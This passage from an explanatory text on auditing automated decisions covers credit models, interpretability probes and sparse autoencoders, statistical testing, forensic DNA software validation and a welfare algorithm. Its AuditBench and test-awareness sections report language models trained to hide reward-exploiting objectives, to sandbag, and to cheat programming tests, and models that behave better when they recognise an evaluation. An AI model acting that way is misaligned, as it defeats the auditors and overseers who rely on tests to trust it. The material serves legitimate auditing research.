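A regulator could avoid these difficulties by allowing only models it can understand completely. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, use economic theory to ask when that would be worth the loss of accuracy. In their model, a lender builds the scoring system and a regulator oversees it, but the two want somewhat different scores. The regulator can understand only a short description of a complex system, which consists of the coefficients in a linear regression of the system's scores on a few variables.

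The regulator can restrict the lender to simple linear models, which it controls fully. Or it can allow any model and prescribe only the coefficients in the description. The lender's best response to the second policy is

f(x) = x_S·β + r(x)

where x_S contains the variables in the description and β the coefficients that the regulator prescribes. The remainder r(x) is whatever the lender would have chosen anyway. Let R be the regulator's ideal model and L the lender's. If both policies use the same variables, the regulator does better by allowing complex models exactly when

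min_β E[(L(x) − R(x) − x_S·β)²] < min_β E[(R(x) − x_S·β)²]

The left side is the part of their disagreement that the description cannot capture, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model cannot capture. Simple models are therefore best only when the disagreement is large and complicated, or when the ideal model was already nearly simple. If the two parties want the same prediction for each applicant and differ only in which applicants matter most to them, then under the theory the regulator should not restrict the model, because a flexible enough model can serve everyone.

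The choice of description matters too. An earlier version by Blattner and colleagues uses a lender that earns high fees from people who borrow heavily on their cards, and so wants to understate their risk. Suppose these heavy users make up 30% of applicants with past defaults and 30% of those without, and the lender wants to give them a relative advantage of 0.10. The regulator checks the average risk score and how it varies with past defaults. The lender can lower heavy users' scores by 0.07 and raise everyone else's by 0.03. The average stays the same for applicants with and without past defaults (0.3 × 0.07 = 0.7 × 0.03), so the lender passes.

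A regulator that compared heavy users with everyone else would detect the distortion. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted description, because it covers the variables that best predict where the two sides disagree. Standard tools are meant to summarise the model's average behaviour instead. If the concern is unequal treatment of ethnic groups, the best variables to include are those that predict group membership, even if they have little effect on the score.

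The test of the theory used about 300,000 American credit records of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used 518 variables and the descriptions used five. The table shows how much more often each model would approve applicants from the majority than from minorities if the lender accepted everyone predicted to have at least an 85% chance of repaying.

| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Mean squared error |
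|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general description | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted description | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

The complex model with a targeted description was more accurate than either simple model and approved the groups at more similar rates. But the gap in approval rates nearly disappeared partly because of the 85% threshold. Under the complex model, the average difference between the groups' predicted repayment chances was still 4.0 points, slightly more than the 3.5 points under the regulator's preferred simple model.

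The simple models were also weak competitors, since each was a linear regression on five variables. Rudin would presumably offer something better, such as an additive model. The results are strong evidence against demanding very simple models, but they don't settle whether banks need unreadable ones. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows where the lender's interests diverge from its own and what the right coefficients are. Still, it answers part of Bordt and colleagues' objection to explanations, because the regulator rather than the bank chooses the description.

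### Tools for large neural networks

None of these methods helps an auditor much with a large language model, which has billions of weights and takes text instead of a table of features. Suppose a lender uses one to assess applicants from their bank statements and covering letters, with dates of birth removed. An auditor suspects that the model infers age from other details and rates some applicants lower because of it.

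A probe can test whether the model has picked up the information. The auditor collects applications from people of known age, runs the model on each and records the activations at one layer, a long list of numbers h. The auditor then fits a small classifier to them, for example

p(under 35) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability, and w and b are fitted to the data. Finally, the auditor checks the classifier on new applications. If it does no better than chance, this is some evidence that the model does not distinguish younger from older applicants. Casper and colleagues make the same argument about a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. If no classifier could tell conservative from liberal users by the chatbot's activations, that would be stronger reassurance than any number of harmless conversations. One failed probe is weaker evidence, because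 a different classifier or layer might have succeeded. A successful probe shows only that the information is there, and the model may not use it.

Probes also require the auditor to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find internal features without such a guess. It is a second network that turns each h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Its training typically minimises

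‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

where ĥ is the rebuilt version. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most entries at zero. The auditor reads the texts that make a given entry large and gives it a label, such as "mentions of retirement". When the model refuses someone, the auditor can see which labelled entries were active. The labels are interpretations, so two auditors might choose different ones.

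To find out whether the model uses the information, the auditor has to intervene. In the simplest method, the auditor subtracts the average activation for younger applicants from the average for older ones to get a vector v. While the model processes a new application, the auditor replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the intervention, and checks whether the decision changes. The auditor should repeat this with random vectors of the same size, since any large enough disturbance may change a decision. Even a clear result needs careful interpretation, because v may also reflect traits correlated with age, such as longer credit histories.

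### Searching for a planted objective

It is hard to tell how well such tools work, because auditors rarely know the right answer. To test them, researchers plant a flaw and ask others to find it. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that this was its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. In another such experiment, teams with only black-box access failed to identify models that had been trained to underperform on purpose.

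Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team can't repeat the search once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation, in copies of an openly available language model. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent questioned each model, with one extra tool at a time, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times on each combination of model and tool, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

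The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools were black-box ones that used a second language model to write many varied prompts. One of these, which gave the target model raw text to continue outside the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Such tools require more control than a customer has in a chat window, so an auditor with "black-box access" should ask exactly what kind of input it allows.

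Tools that looked inside the models helped less, and their benefit depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On the easiest group of models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool added a direction to the activations meant to make the model more honest. It reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

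Individual cases were more encouraging. The agent found one easy model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features about regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

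In other cases, the agent had the evidence but didn't understand what it meant. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code to pass the specific tests. The autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards, and a human expert or a stronger model might have learned more from the same evidence.

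Developers already use interpretability tools alongside behavioural tests. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes experimenting with sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another and the output. The clearest example of what these tools can add involves models that recognise when they are being tested. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment score of 0% in one evaluation, which is all an auditor would have found through conversation alone. The score rose to 8% when researchers subtracted the direction in the model's activations associated with awareness of being tested.

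The same post supports a proposal from Google DeepMind's interpretability team to judge tools by their success at practical tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. But it raises the problem of how anyone would notice that a practice task had stopped resembling the real problem. AuditBench may have this weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that brief extra training changes only a small, readable part of a model, so planted behaviours could be easier to find than ones that develop throughout its training.

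## What testing can and cannot establish

However much an auditor learns about how a model works internally, someone still has to run it on cases and decide whether the results are good enough. A test consists of the cases, a measure of how the model did on them, and a pass mark fixed in advance. A bank testing a lending model might take 1,000 of last year's loans, measure the share of borrowers who defaulted, and require that share to be below 4%.

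A system can fail a test only if the test has a pass mark. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a review of 341 academic audit studies, notes that auditors' standards range from a list of principles to an exact threshold. A bank can always claim to have met a principle such as "fairness" if nobody has decided what would breach it.

The choice of cases needs just as much care. The bank knows which of its past borrowers repaid, but it has no such record for the people it refused. It can therefore count the loans it should not have made, but not the applicants it should have accepted, who may include the 32-year-old. To find out, it would have to lend to some people whose scores are above the limit and see whether they repaid. The bank can also use invented applications to try unusual combinations of facts, but it cannot learn from them whether real applicants would repay.

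Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether they built the system they specified. If the specification requires the system to reject an application that leaves the balance blank, and the system treats the missing balance as $0, it fails verification. Validation checks whether the system is fit for its use. A system that follows its specification can still fail validation, for instance if the engineers trained it on loans from boom years and the bank uses it in a recession.

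Validation has to cover how people use the system. New York City requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave open whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process. An audit of the software alone would miss recruiters who follow the software's advice for men but ignore it for women.

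### Two calculations on the bank's model

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans, and the model approves 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The approval rates are 60% and 42%, so the impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. With 30 more approvals for women, 240 in total, the ratio would have been 0.80.

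The ratio doesn't show why the gap exists. The women may have had lower incomes, or the model may treat men and women with the same finances differently. The bank would need other tests to find out. The ratio also doesn't measure repayment, so the bank could reach 0.80 by approving 30 more women at random.

The gap could also be partly due to chance. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose the auditor presumes that the model complies, meaning its true ratio is at least 0.80. If the true ratio were exactly 0.80, fewer than 2% of samples of 1,000 applicants would show a ratio of 0.70 or lower. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation can therefore reject the presumption. If the sample had only 50 men and 50 women, and 30 men and 21 women were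 approved, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance would produce a ratio that low about a quarter of the time, so the auditor could not reject the presumption.

The auditor could instead presume that the model does not comply and require the bank to prove otherwise. With 100 applicants, even a ratio of 0.90 would not be enough, because the true ratio could easily be below 0.80. Cen and Alur argue that the presumption affects how much data a company discloses. A bank has a reason to hand over more data if it must prove its compliance than if the law presumes it, in which case it has a reason to hand over as little as possible. New York's rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify which presumption applies. A fair tool may never produce a significant result under a presumption of compliance, however much data the employer supplies.

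An auditor who runs many tests is also likely to get false alarms. Twenty independent tests of a fair model, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

The second calculation concerns the bank's rule that a change of sex alone must never change a decision. The auditor draws 3,000 applications at random, changes only the applicant's sex on each, and finds that no decision changes. If the model fails on a share p of all applications, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

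That limit still allows nearly 200 failures at a bank with 200,000 applicants a year. The auditor would need about 30,000 cases to lower the limit to 0.01%. The cases must also be independent, so 30 slightly different versions of each of 100 applications don't count as 3,000 cases.

The limit that testing puts on the failure rate applies only to cases like those tested. If 1% of applicants are over 75, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 of them. If the system makes no errors on those 30, that only puts its failure rate for the group below about 10%.

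### The case for testing instead of explaining

Some writers on medicine argue that a system with good enough test results doesn't need to be explainable. The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019, and Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made a similar one in 2021. *The AI/ML Wars* (Mayo, 2022) and *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) discuss these arguments, which have four main premises.

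The first premise is that outcomes matter most. Patients want treatment that works, and a system that makes fewer mistakes harms fewer of them. Buijsman connects this premise with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. On that view, criminal trials are a just procedure if they convict the guilty and free the innocent often enough, even though they sometimes get a case wrong.

The second premise is that testing can establish whether something works even if nobody knows how. Ghassemi and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Scientists have competing accounts of how the drug relieves pain, but many randomised trials, which assign patients to a treatment by chance, have shown it to be safe and effective.

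According to the third premise, explanations are a poor guide to what works. Surgeons once removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because a plausible theory predicted that this would keep the disease from returning. Trials later showed that the theory was false. Ghassemi and colleagues add that the methods for explaining AI systems have no performance guarantees of their own.

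The fourth premise is that explainability reduces accuracy. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because doctors can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. London and Ghassemi's group both conclude that regulators should demand thorough testing instead of explanations.

The fourth premise is the weakest for lending, since readable models often perform nearly as well as opaque ones on credit data. Buijsman also cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between readability and performance. The third premise is stronger because explanation methods often disagree, though *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues in reply that even an approximate explanation can make doctors who use an AI system more accurate.

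Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that a hospital can require both testing and explanation rather than choose between them. They note that trials are slow and expensive and often enrol patients unlike those doctors treat. An explanation can help developers discard an implausible model before they spend money on a trial. London could accept this, because it makes explanation an aid for developers, not a condition of use. The harder objections concern the first two premises.

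### What good results leave open

A system may be used in conditions that its tests did not cover. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have removed the care that kept those patients alive.

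London answers that the hospital should use a system only for the decision it was tested for. This is correct, but someone first has to notice that predicting deaths under normal care differs from deciding who needs care. In this case, a readable model trained on the same data exposed the pattern. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works beyond its original setting. An explanation can't establish whether a $4,000 balance still predicts default after interest rates rise, but if it shows that the model depends heavily on balances, the bank knows to check that relationship against new repayment records.

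Testing can also miss rare failures. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Few testers would have thought of the moon, and a random sample of ordinary driving might have missed it. If engineers had known that the software relied mainly on colour and shape, they could have looked for other round, orange objects. Interpretability tools can improve the choice of test cases in this way, but they also miss many faults, so they can't guarantee a complete set.

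Cen and Alur acknowledge that even a complete test may not show a refused applicant whether the model made a mistake in their case. The comparison with medicines is weakest here, because a patient notices when a painkiller doesn't work and the doctor can try another, but a refused borrower gets no chance to show that the bank was wrong. *“Just” Accuracy?* argues, in reply to London, that fairness towards people who compete for scarce medical resources, whose position is closer to the borrower's, requires explainability.

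A defender of testing could reply, following Rawls, that a decision is acceptable if it comes from a just procedure that the bank applies consistently. But people can also appeal court decisions, and to do so they need something to dispute. Buijsman points out that people can accept all the facts in their case and still object to the reasoning. The 32-year-old can't do that with only an error rate, because it doesn't show the reasoning behind the decision.

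### Whether outcomes favour explanations

Buijsman, of TU Delft, also objects that even someone who cares only about outcomes should usually want explanations. In high-stakes settings a person typically makes the final decision, so an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions.

In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. They kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system. Another experiment showed the opposite problem. When 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

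These results show that the bank should test its loan officers and its model together, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman reports that feature importance scores and counterfactuals made little or no difference to people's decisions in several studies. A few explanations designed for a particular task reduced overreliance. In another experiment, people who received only answers from a chatbot relied on it more than those who also received explanations, and kept relying on it after its accuracy fell.

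Many defenders of testing could accept all this. Mayo quotes Babic and colleagues, who reject a strict requirement of explainability but want trials of how medical AI performs when its intended users work with it. Such a trial could have revealed both the stubborn participants and the careless recruiters. The evidence on reliance is therefore a good argument against testing a model without its users, but a weaker argument for explanations.

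Buijsman's second argument is more persuasive. An organisation improves its decisions over time by correcting mistakes, and it can do this better if it knows why they happened. Results at launch don't measure this ability. He admits that engineers often can't make a precise repair even when they know the cause, because their main option is to retrain the system. He also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these problems, outcomes give no reason to reject it.

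He proposes changing what the system does. He describes a health insurer that automatically pays claims with high scores and sends the rest to employees, who judge them without help from AI. The bank could likewise let its model approve the safest applicants and have loan officers decide the other cases without seeing the score. A person could then give reasons for every refusal, although the bank would have to pay for the officers' time and test their decisions for bias too.

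### How an explanation can make testing cheaper

Explanations and tests can also work together. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a bank's hidden model uses a feature such as age. The auditor submits applications, and the bank returns a decision and an explanation for each.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in age. If age changes the decision in more than a fraction ε of such pairs, the auditor needs roughly (1/ε) ln(1/δ) pairs to detect this with probability 1 − δ. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,000 pairs, as in the earlier calculation.

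An auditor who knows that the model is linear, with one fixed weight for each feature, needs fewer queries. Learning the weights takes on the order of d log(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of features. For 87 features and the same ε, this comes to about 600, ignoring a constant factor. Yadav and colleagues prove that the auditor needs only one query if given an honest counterfactual.

A case with three features shows why. Measure age in tens of years, and income and balance in units of $20,000, so that the 32-year-old becomes (3.2, 2.5, 0.2). Suppose another lender calculates

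points = 0 × age + 3 × income + 4 × balance

and lends to anyone with at least 10.8 points. The applicant has 8.3, which is 2.5 too few. The counterfactual must be the nearest successful applicant by straight-line distance. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, and the weights (0, 3, 4) give the direction of that path. The changes are therefore proportional to the weights:

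x′ − x = 2.5 / (0² + 3² + 4²) × (0, 3, 4) = (0, 0.3, 0.4)

The counterfactual is a 32-year-old with an income of $56,000 and a balance of $12,000. Age stays the same because changing it would move the counterfactual further from the applicant without adding any points. If age had a weight of 1 and the limit were 14.1 points, the applicant would be 2.6 points short and the changes would be (0.1, 0.3, 0.4). The counterfactual would be 33 years old, which would show the auditor that the model uses age.

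Whether the shortcut works depends on the distance formula. If the lender added up the changes instead, the nearest counterfactual would leave income at $50,000 and raise the balance to $16,500. The auditor using the shortcut would then wrongly conclude that the model ignores income.

The shortcut also doesn't work for the bank's 250 trees, because they have no single set of weights. Yadav and colleagues tested single decision trees, using the path of splits behind each decision as the explanation. On credit card data, their auditor needed an average of 54 queries to find that a tree with 1,030 nodes used sex, compared with 905 for random pairs. Other explanations help less. An anchor, which describes a region around the applicant where the decision stays the same, may save no queries in the worst case.

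All of this assumes the bank is honest. If the bank answers every query with a model other than the one it actually uses, the auditor cannot tell. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead.

A lender might also report its decisions truthfully but explain them falsely. To hide its use of age, the lender that gives age a weight of 1 could report a 32-year-old with an income of $56,240 and a balance of $12,320 as the nearest successful applicant. The auditor can submit those figures and confirm that this person would get the loan. But this person is at a distance of 0.52, and the true nearest successful applicant is at 0.51. To expose the lie, the auditor must find a successful applicant closer than 0.52, and only about one in 3,600 random points within that distance would be approved.

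Checking the explanation could therefore take thousands of queries, so using it may save no work. An auditor who distrusts the bank would do better to change applicants' ages and compare the decisions directly, much as Bordt and colleagues recommend.

### Systems that recognise a test

A test result is useful only if the system works the same way during the test as in real use. The bank's 250 trees give the same score to the same figures whoever submits them, so they meet this condition as long as the bank runs the same program both times. Cen and Alur count this consistency as an advantage of AI over human recruiters, who could hide their preferences from an auditor.

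Language models have weakened that advantage. Recent models can often distinguish an evaluation from real use, and some mention it in their written reasoning. This can affect their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment score rose when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, although that intervention may have had other effects.

If a model recognises a test, a failure is still informative, but a pass is weaker evidence. Suppose a lender tries a language model on 3,000 invented applicants and finds no failures. If the model recognised 90% of them as invented and was more careful with those, only the other 300 provide evidence about real applicants. With no failures in 300 cases, the lender can put the failure rate below about 1%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 cases would support. The lender will rarely know what share the model recognised, and if it recognised every case,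 the result sets no upper limit on the failure rate for real applicants. Mayo argues for severe tests, which would probably expose a fault if there were one, but a test that the model recognises may have little chance of exposing it.

Testers can make tests harder to recognize by using real applications and mixing altered copies of them into ordinary work. They can also keep checking decisions after the system launches. None of this would stop a company from altering a system to mislead auditors.

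### The three positions of testers

Testers differ in how much they can see and in what they stand to gain from a good result. Internal testing is done by the organisation that builds or uses the system, for example by the bank's own model reviewers. External aligned testing is done by outsiders who work with the developer or deployer, usually under contract. "Aligned" here describes the testers' position, not AI alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

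In external adversarial testing, the testers are outsiders whose interests oppose the developer's or deployer's, such as journalists investigating the bank or experts whom a defendant hires to challenge a risk score. "Adversarial" again describes the testers, whereas computer scientists often use the word for inputs designed to fool a model.

Other writers instead distinguish first-, second- and third-party auditors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the people and organisations that carry out algorithmic audits, uses these terms, as does the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation.

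| Who tests the bank's model | Term used here | AI Now Institute | Cen and Alur | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own reviewers | Internal | First-party | Internal | Internal |
| A firm the bank hires | External aligned | Second-party | External | Internal |
| A journalist with no contract | External adversarial | Third-party | Third-party | External |

Researchers use "external audit" in conflicting ways. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo yearly audits by independent auditors. Birhane and colleagues call these auditors internal because they have a contract with the platform, while Cen and Alur call them external. If a bank announces an "external audit" by a firm it chose and paid, a reader who knows only Birhane and colleagues' terms would wrongly assume that the auditor had no contract with the bank.

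The other schemes mostly sort testers by contract, while the terms used here also reflect testers' interests. The two approaches often give the same result because, as Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* notes, third-party auditors often represent a group the system affects. But an academic may have neither a contract with the bank nor a conflict with it, and a regulator may cooperate with the bank on one test and use another as evidence against it. Birhane and colleagues also mention auditors whom the government selects and pays. These auditors have a formal role in examining the company but don't depend on it for future work.

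## Internal testing by the organisation responsible

A bank's own reviewers can test a lending model before the bank uses it to refuse anyone. They can read the training data and the code, and ask the engineers why they made each choice. If the model starts to penalise younger applicants after an update in May, the reviewers can compare the April and May versions and find the cause. If they recommend dropping the model, the bank can drop it without waiting for a court.

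Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that external audits mostly happen after a system has begun to affect people. Outside auditors often see only its outputs, because companies protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets.

But an organisation that can test its system may not bother. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports has examined welfare fraud algorithms in five European countries. Its report *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

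When an organisation tests its own system, its findings are less credible because it gains from a good result. The bank's reviewers depend on managers who may want to launch the model for their pay and promotion. The bank also chooses the pass mark and decides which results to publish, so it could run twenty tests and report only the fifteen it passed. In Bovens's terms, the reviewers belong to the actor, and their report needs a forum that can question it. Raji and colleagues, a group of nine of whom eight worked at Google, concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit and may protect the company's reputation. A bad result is easier to believe, since a bank has little reason to invent faults in its own model.

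### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues propose an internal audit procedure called SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. It draws on practice in aerospace, medical devices and finance. Internal auditors use it to check a product against the company's own declared principles before launch. The right-hand column below applies the procedure to the bank.

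| Stage | Main documents | What they might record about the bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | A wrong refusal may push someone to a costlier lender |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved; interview notes; first list of possible failures | The credit team chose the limit of 0.5, and the engineers don't know why |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of required documents; datasheets describing the data; model cards | The training data contain few borrowers under 25 |
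| Testing | Test results; chart ranking the risks | The model treats a missing balance as $0, which is both likely and serious |
| Reflection | Final risk analysis; repair plan; design history file; summary report | The engineers must fix missing balances before launch |

During scoping, the auditors ask whom the system will affect and how, and look for similar products that have caused trouble. They hardly examine the system itself at this stage. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The researchers illustrate the procedure with two invented projects. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, where the worst outcome is that some customers feel annoyed or excluded. The other is a tool for screening reports of child abuse, where a missed case could end in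 a child's death and a false alarm could separate a family.

In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who made which decisions and interview the engineers. Individually sensible choices can combine to cause harm. For example, one team at the bank might replace missing balances with zero, and another might later add a heavy penalty for low balances. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and what would happen if it did.

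In artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents that the product team should already have written. If some are missing, the auditors may be able to make the team write them. This stage can reveal a weakness before anyone runs a test. The datasheet for the photo booth's training pictures records that about 78% of the people in them were 45 or younger, so the auditors know to check whether the camera recognises older people's smiles.

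The auditors then test the system, starting with the failures that seem most important. They choose inputs likely to provoke those failures and test combinations of characteristics, since a model may work for women and for older people but not for older women. They rank the risks by likelihood and severity.

In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The photo booth company might add more varied faces to its training data and make the automatic shutter optional. The child abuse project might end at this stage. The records go into a design history file, an idea from medical device regulation, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. An auditor investigating the 32-year-old's refusal a year later would need such a file.

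The procedure doesn't set a pass mark, so auditors who find that a model makes more errors for one group than another can't use it to decide how close the error rates have to be. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt something like the tolerable-risk thresholds of safety engineering, but they don't propose any figures. Their examples are hypothetical, so we can't tell from them how many faults the procedure would catch in practice. They note that in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks.

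### DNA-matching software in criminal trials

American forensic laboratories already have to test the software they use on DNA evidence. A swab from a crime scene may contain DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software compares the mixture with a suspect's DNA profile and calculates a likelihood ratio, for example

LR = P(DNA result | suspect and two unknown people) / P(DNA result | three unknown people)

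A ratio of 1,000 means that the result is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if a stranger did. The odds that the suspect contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they aren't necessarily 1,000 to 1. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect didn't contribute. The analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the mixture, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio greatly.

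The developer tests the software first, and each laboratory must then carry out its own study, called an internal validation, before using the software in criminal cases. One purpose is to establish a range of samples on which the software works, such as mixtures of up to four people with a certain minimum amount of DNA.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five validation reports with ASB 018, a standard that the American Academy of Forensic Sciences Standards Board published in 2020. Two of the reports came from New York City's laboratory and the others from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County in Florida. All five concerned STRmix, a program that 91 American laboratories were using by March 2025, according to its developers.

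All five reports could be read as complying with the standard, but only Maryland claims that its report does, and three of the others are older than the standard. Jin and colleagues read unclear requirements as permissively as possible because they wanted to know how little a laboratory could do and still comply. A strict accreditor might therefore reject some of these reports.

None of the four laboratories used the errors it found to limit the kinds of sample it would analyse. In Maryland's study, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". New York's first report described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". Colorado's report advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations like one that had produced false negatives. One New York report treated ratios between 0.001 and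 1,000 as uninformative, but a false match with a much higher ratio could still reach a jury.

Some of the tests also left out the analyst. In New York's second study, analysts underestimated the number of people in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software wrongly excluded some true contributors in such cases. Maryland and Palm Beach gave the software the correct number, which nobody knows for certain in a real case. New York's report said a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratory hadn't tested whether analysts did.

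The studies varied widely in size. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures to test how well the software identified contributors and excluded others. Even if all 17 cases were independent and none failed, they would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 16%. Maryland used a single four-person sample to test whether repeated runs gave similar ratios.

An outsider would struggle to check the results. The reports often describe their samples as "varying" in the amount of DNA or the overlap between people's profiles, without giving full ranges. New York's first report says that people who had not contributed to a sample received very low or zero ratios, but its charts show several false positives, and it doesn't list their exact values. Colorado's report includes a memo saying that the developer had submitted the summary and data files, which suggests that the developer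 carried out some or all of the study.

### How the wording of ASB 018 allowed this

Jin and colleagues attribute these gaps mostly to vague verbs and undefined terms. The right-hand column lists the minimum that would satisfy each provision under their permissive reading.

| Wording of the standard | The least a laboratory can do |
|---|---|
| Studies "shall address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Report something about each, without a pass mark |
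| Studies shall "consider the effect" of a wrong number of contributors | Change the number and note whether the ratio rises or falls, without counting errors |
| The laboratory "shall perform sufficient studies" | Test two samples, without justifying the number |
| It is "incumbent upon" laboratories to keep results for third parties to examine | Keep a report that omits values an outsider would need |

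Two samples without a failure would leave room for a failure rate of up to about 78%.

The standard defines validation as a check against "predetermined specifications", but does not require the laboratory to write any. It also says that validation should determine the software's "limitations", without defining the term. A separate factsheet explains that these are limits on the DNA profiles for which the program works, but a laboratory has to comply only with the standard. The standard also defines the system as software, or software and hardware, which leaves out the analyst.

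ASB 018 could have let laboratories choose their own figures but required them to write the figures down before testing. Jin and colleagues recommend this kind of precision. A bank's policy could likewise state the highest error rate the bank will accept for any age group and forbid using the model for groups above that rate. A policy that only tells reviewers to "consider" younger applicants would be very hard to breach.

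Validation matters in court because a judge may have to decide whether DNA evidence is reliable enough for a jury. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court in Pennsylvania counted the software's compliance with ASB and other standards in favour of admitting the evidence. But federal courts in *Ortiz* (2024) and *Johnston* (2025) excluded results because the samples fell outside the ranges the laboratories had validated. In *Lewis* (2020), a court admitted some results and excluded others on similar grounds. So some laboratories' studies clearly do support limits, and those limits can protect defendants. The defence can't argue that a sample exceeded a laboratory's limits if the laboratory set none.

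Five reports on one program can't represent every laboratory. Jin and colleagues expected around 100 such reports to exist in the United States, but the only central public repository they knew of held five. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software, which gives them relevant experience but also a professional stake in the debate.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

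Amsterdam's welfare department began developing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, in 2019. A selected applicant might have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of the applications with errors.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, so the city's staff could see how each feature affected the score. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model's 15 features included whether applicants had previously applied for or received benefits, the total value of their assets and the number of addresses they had on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

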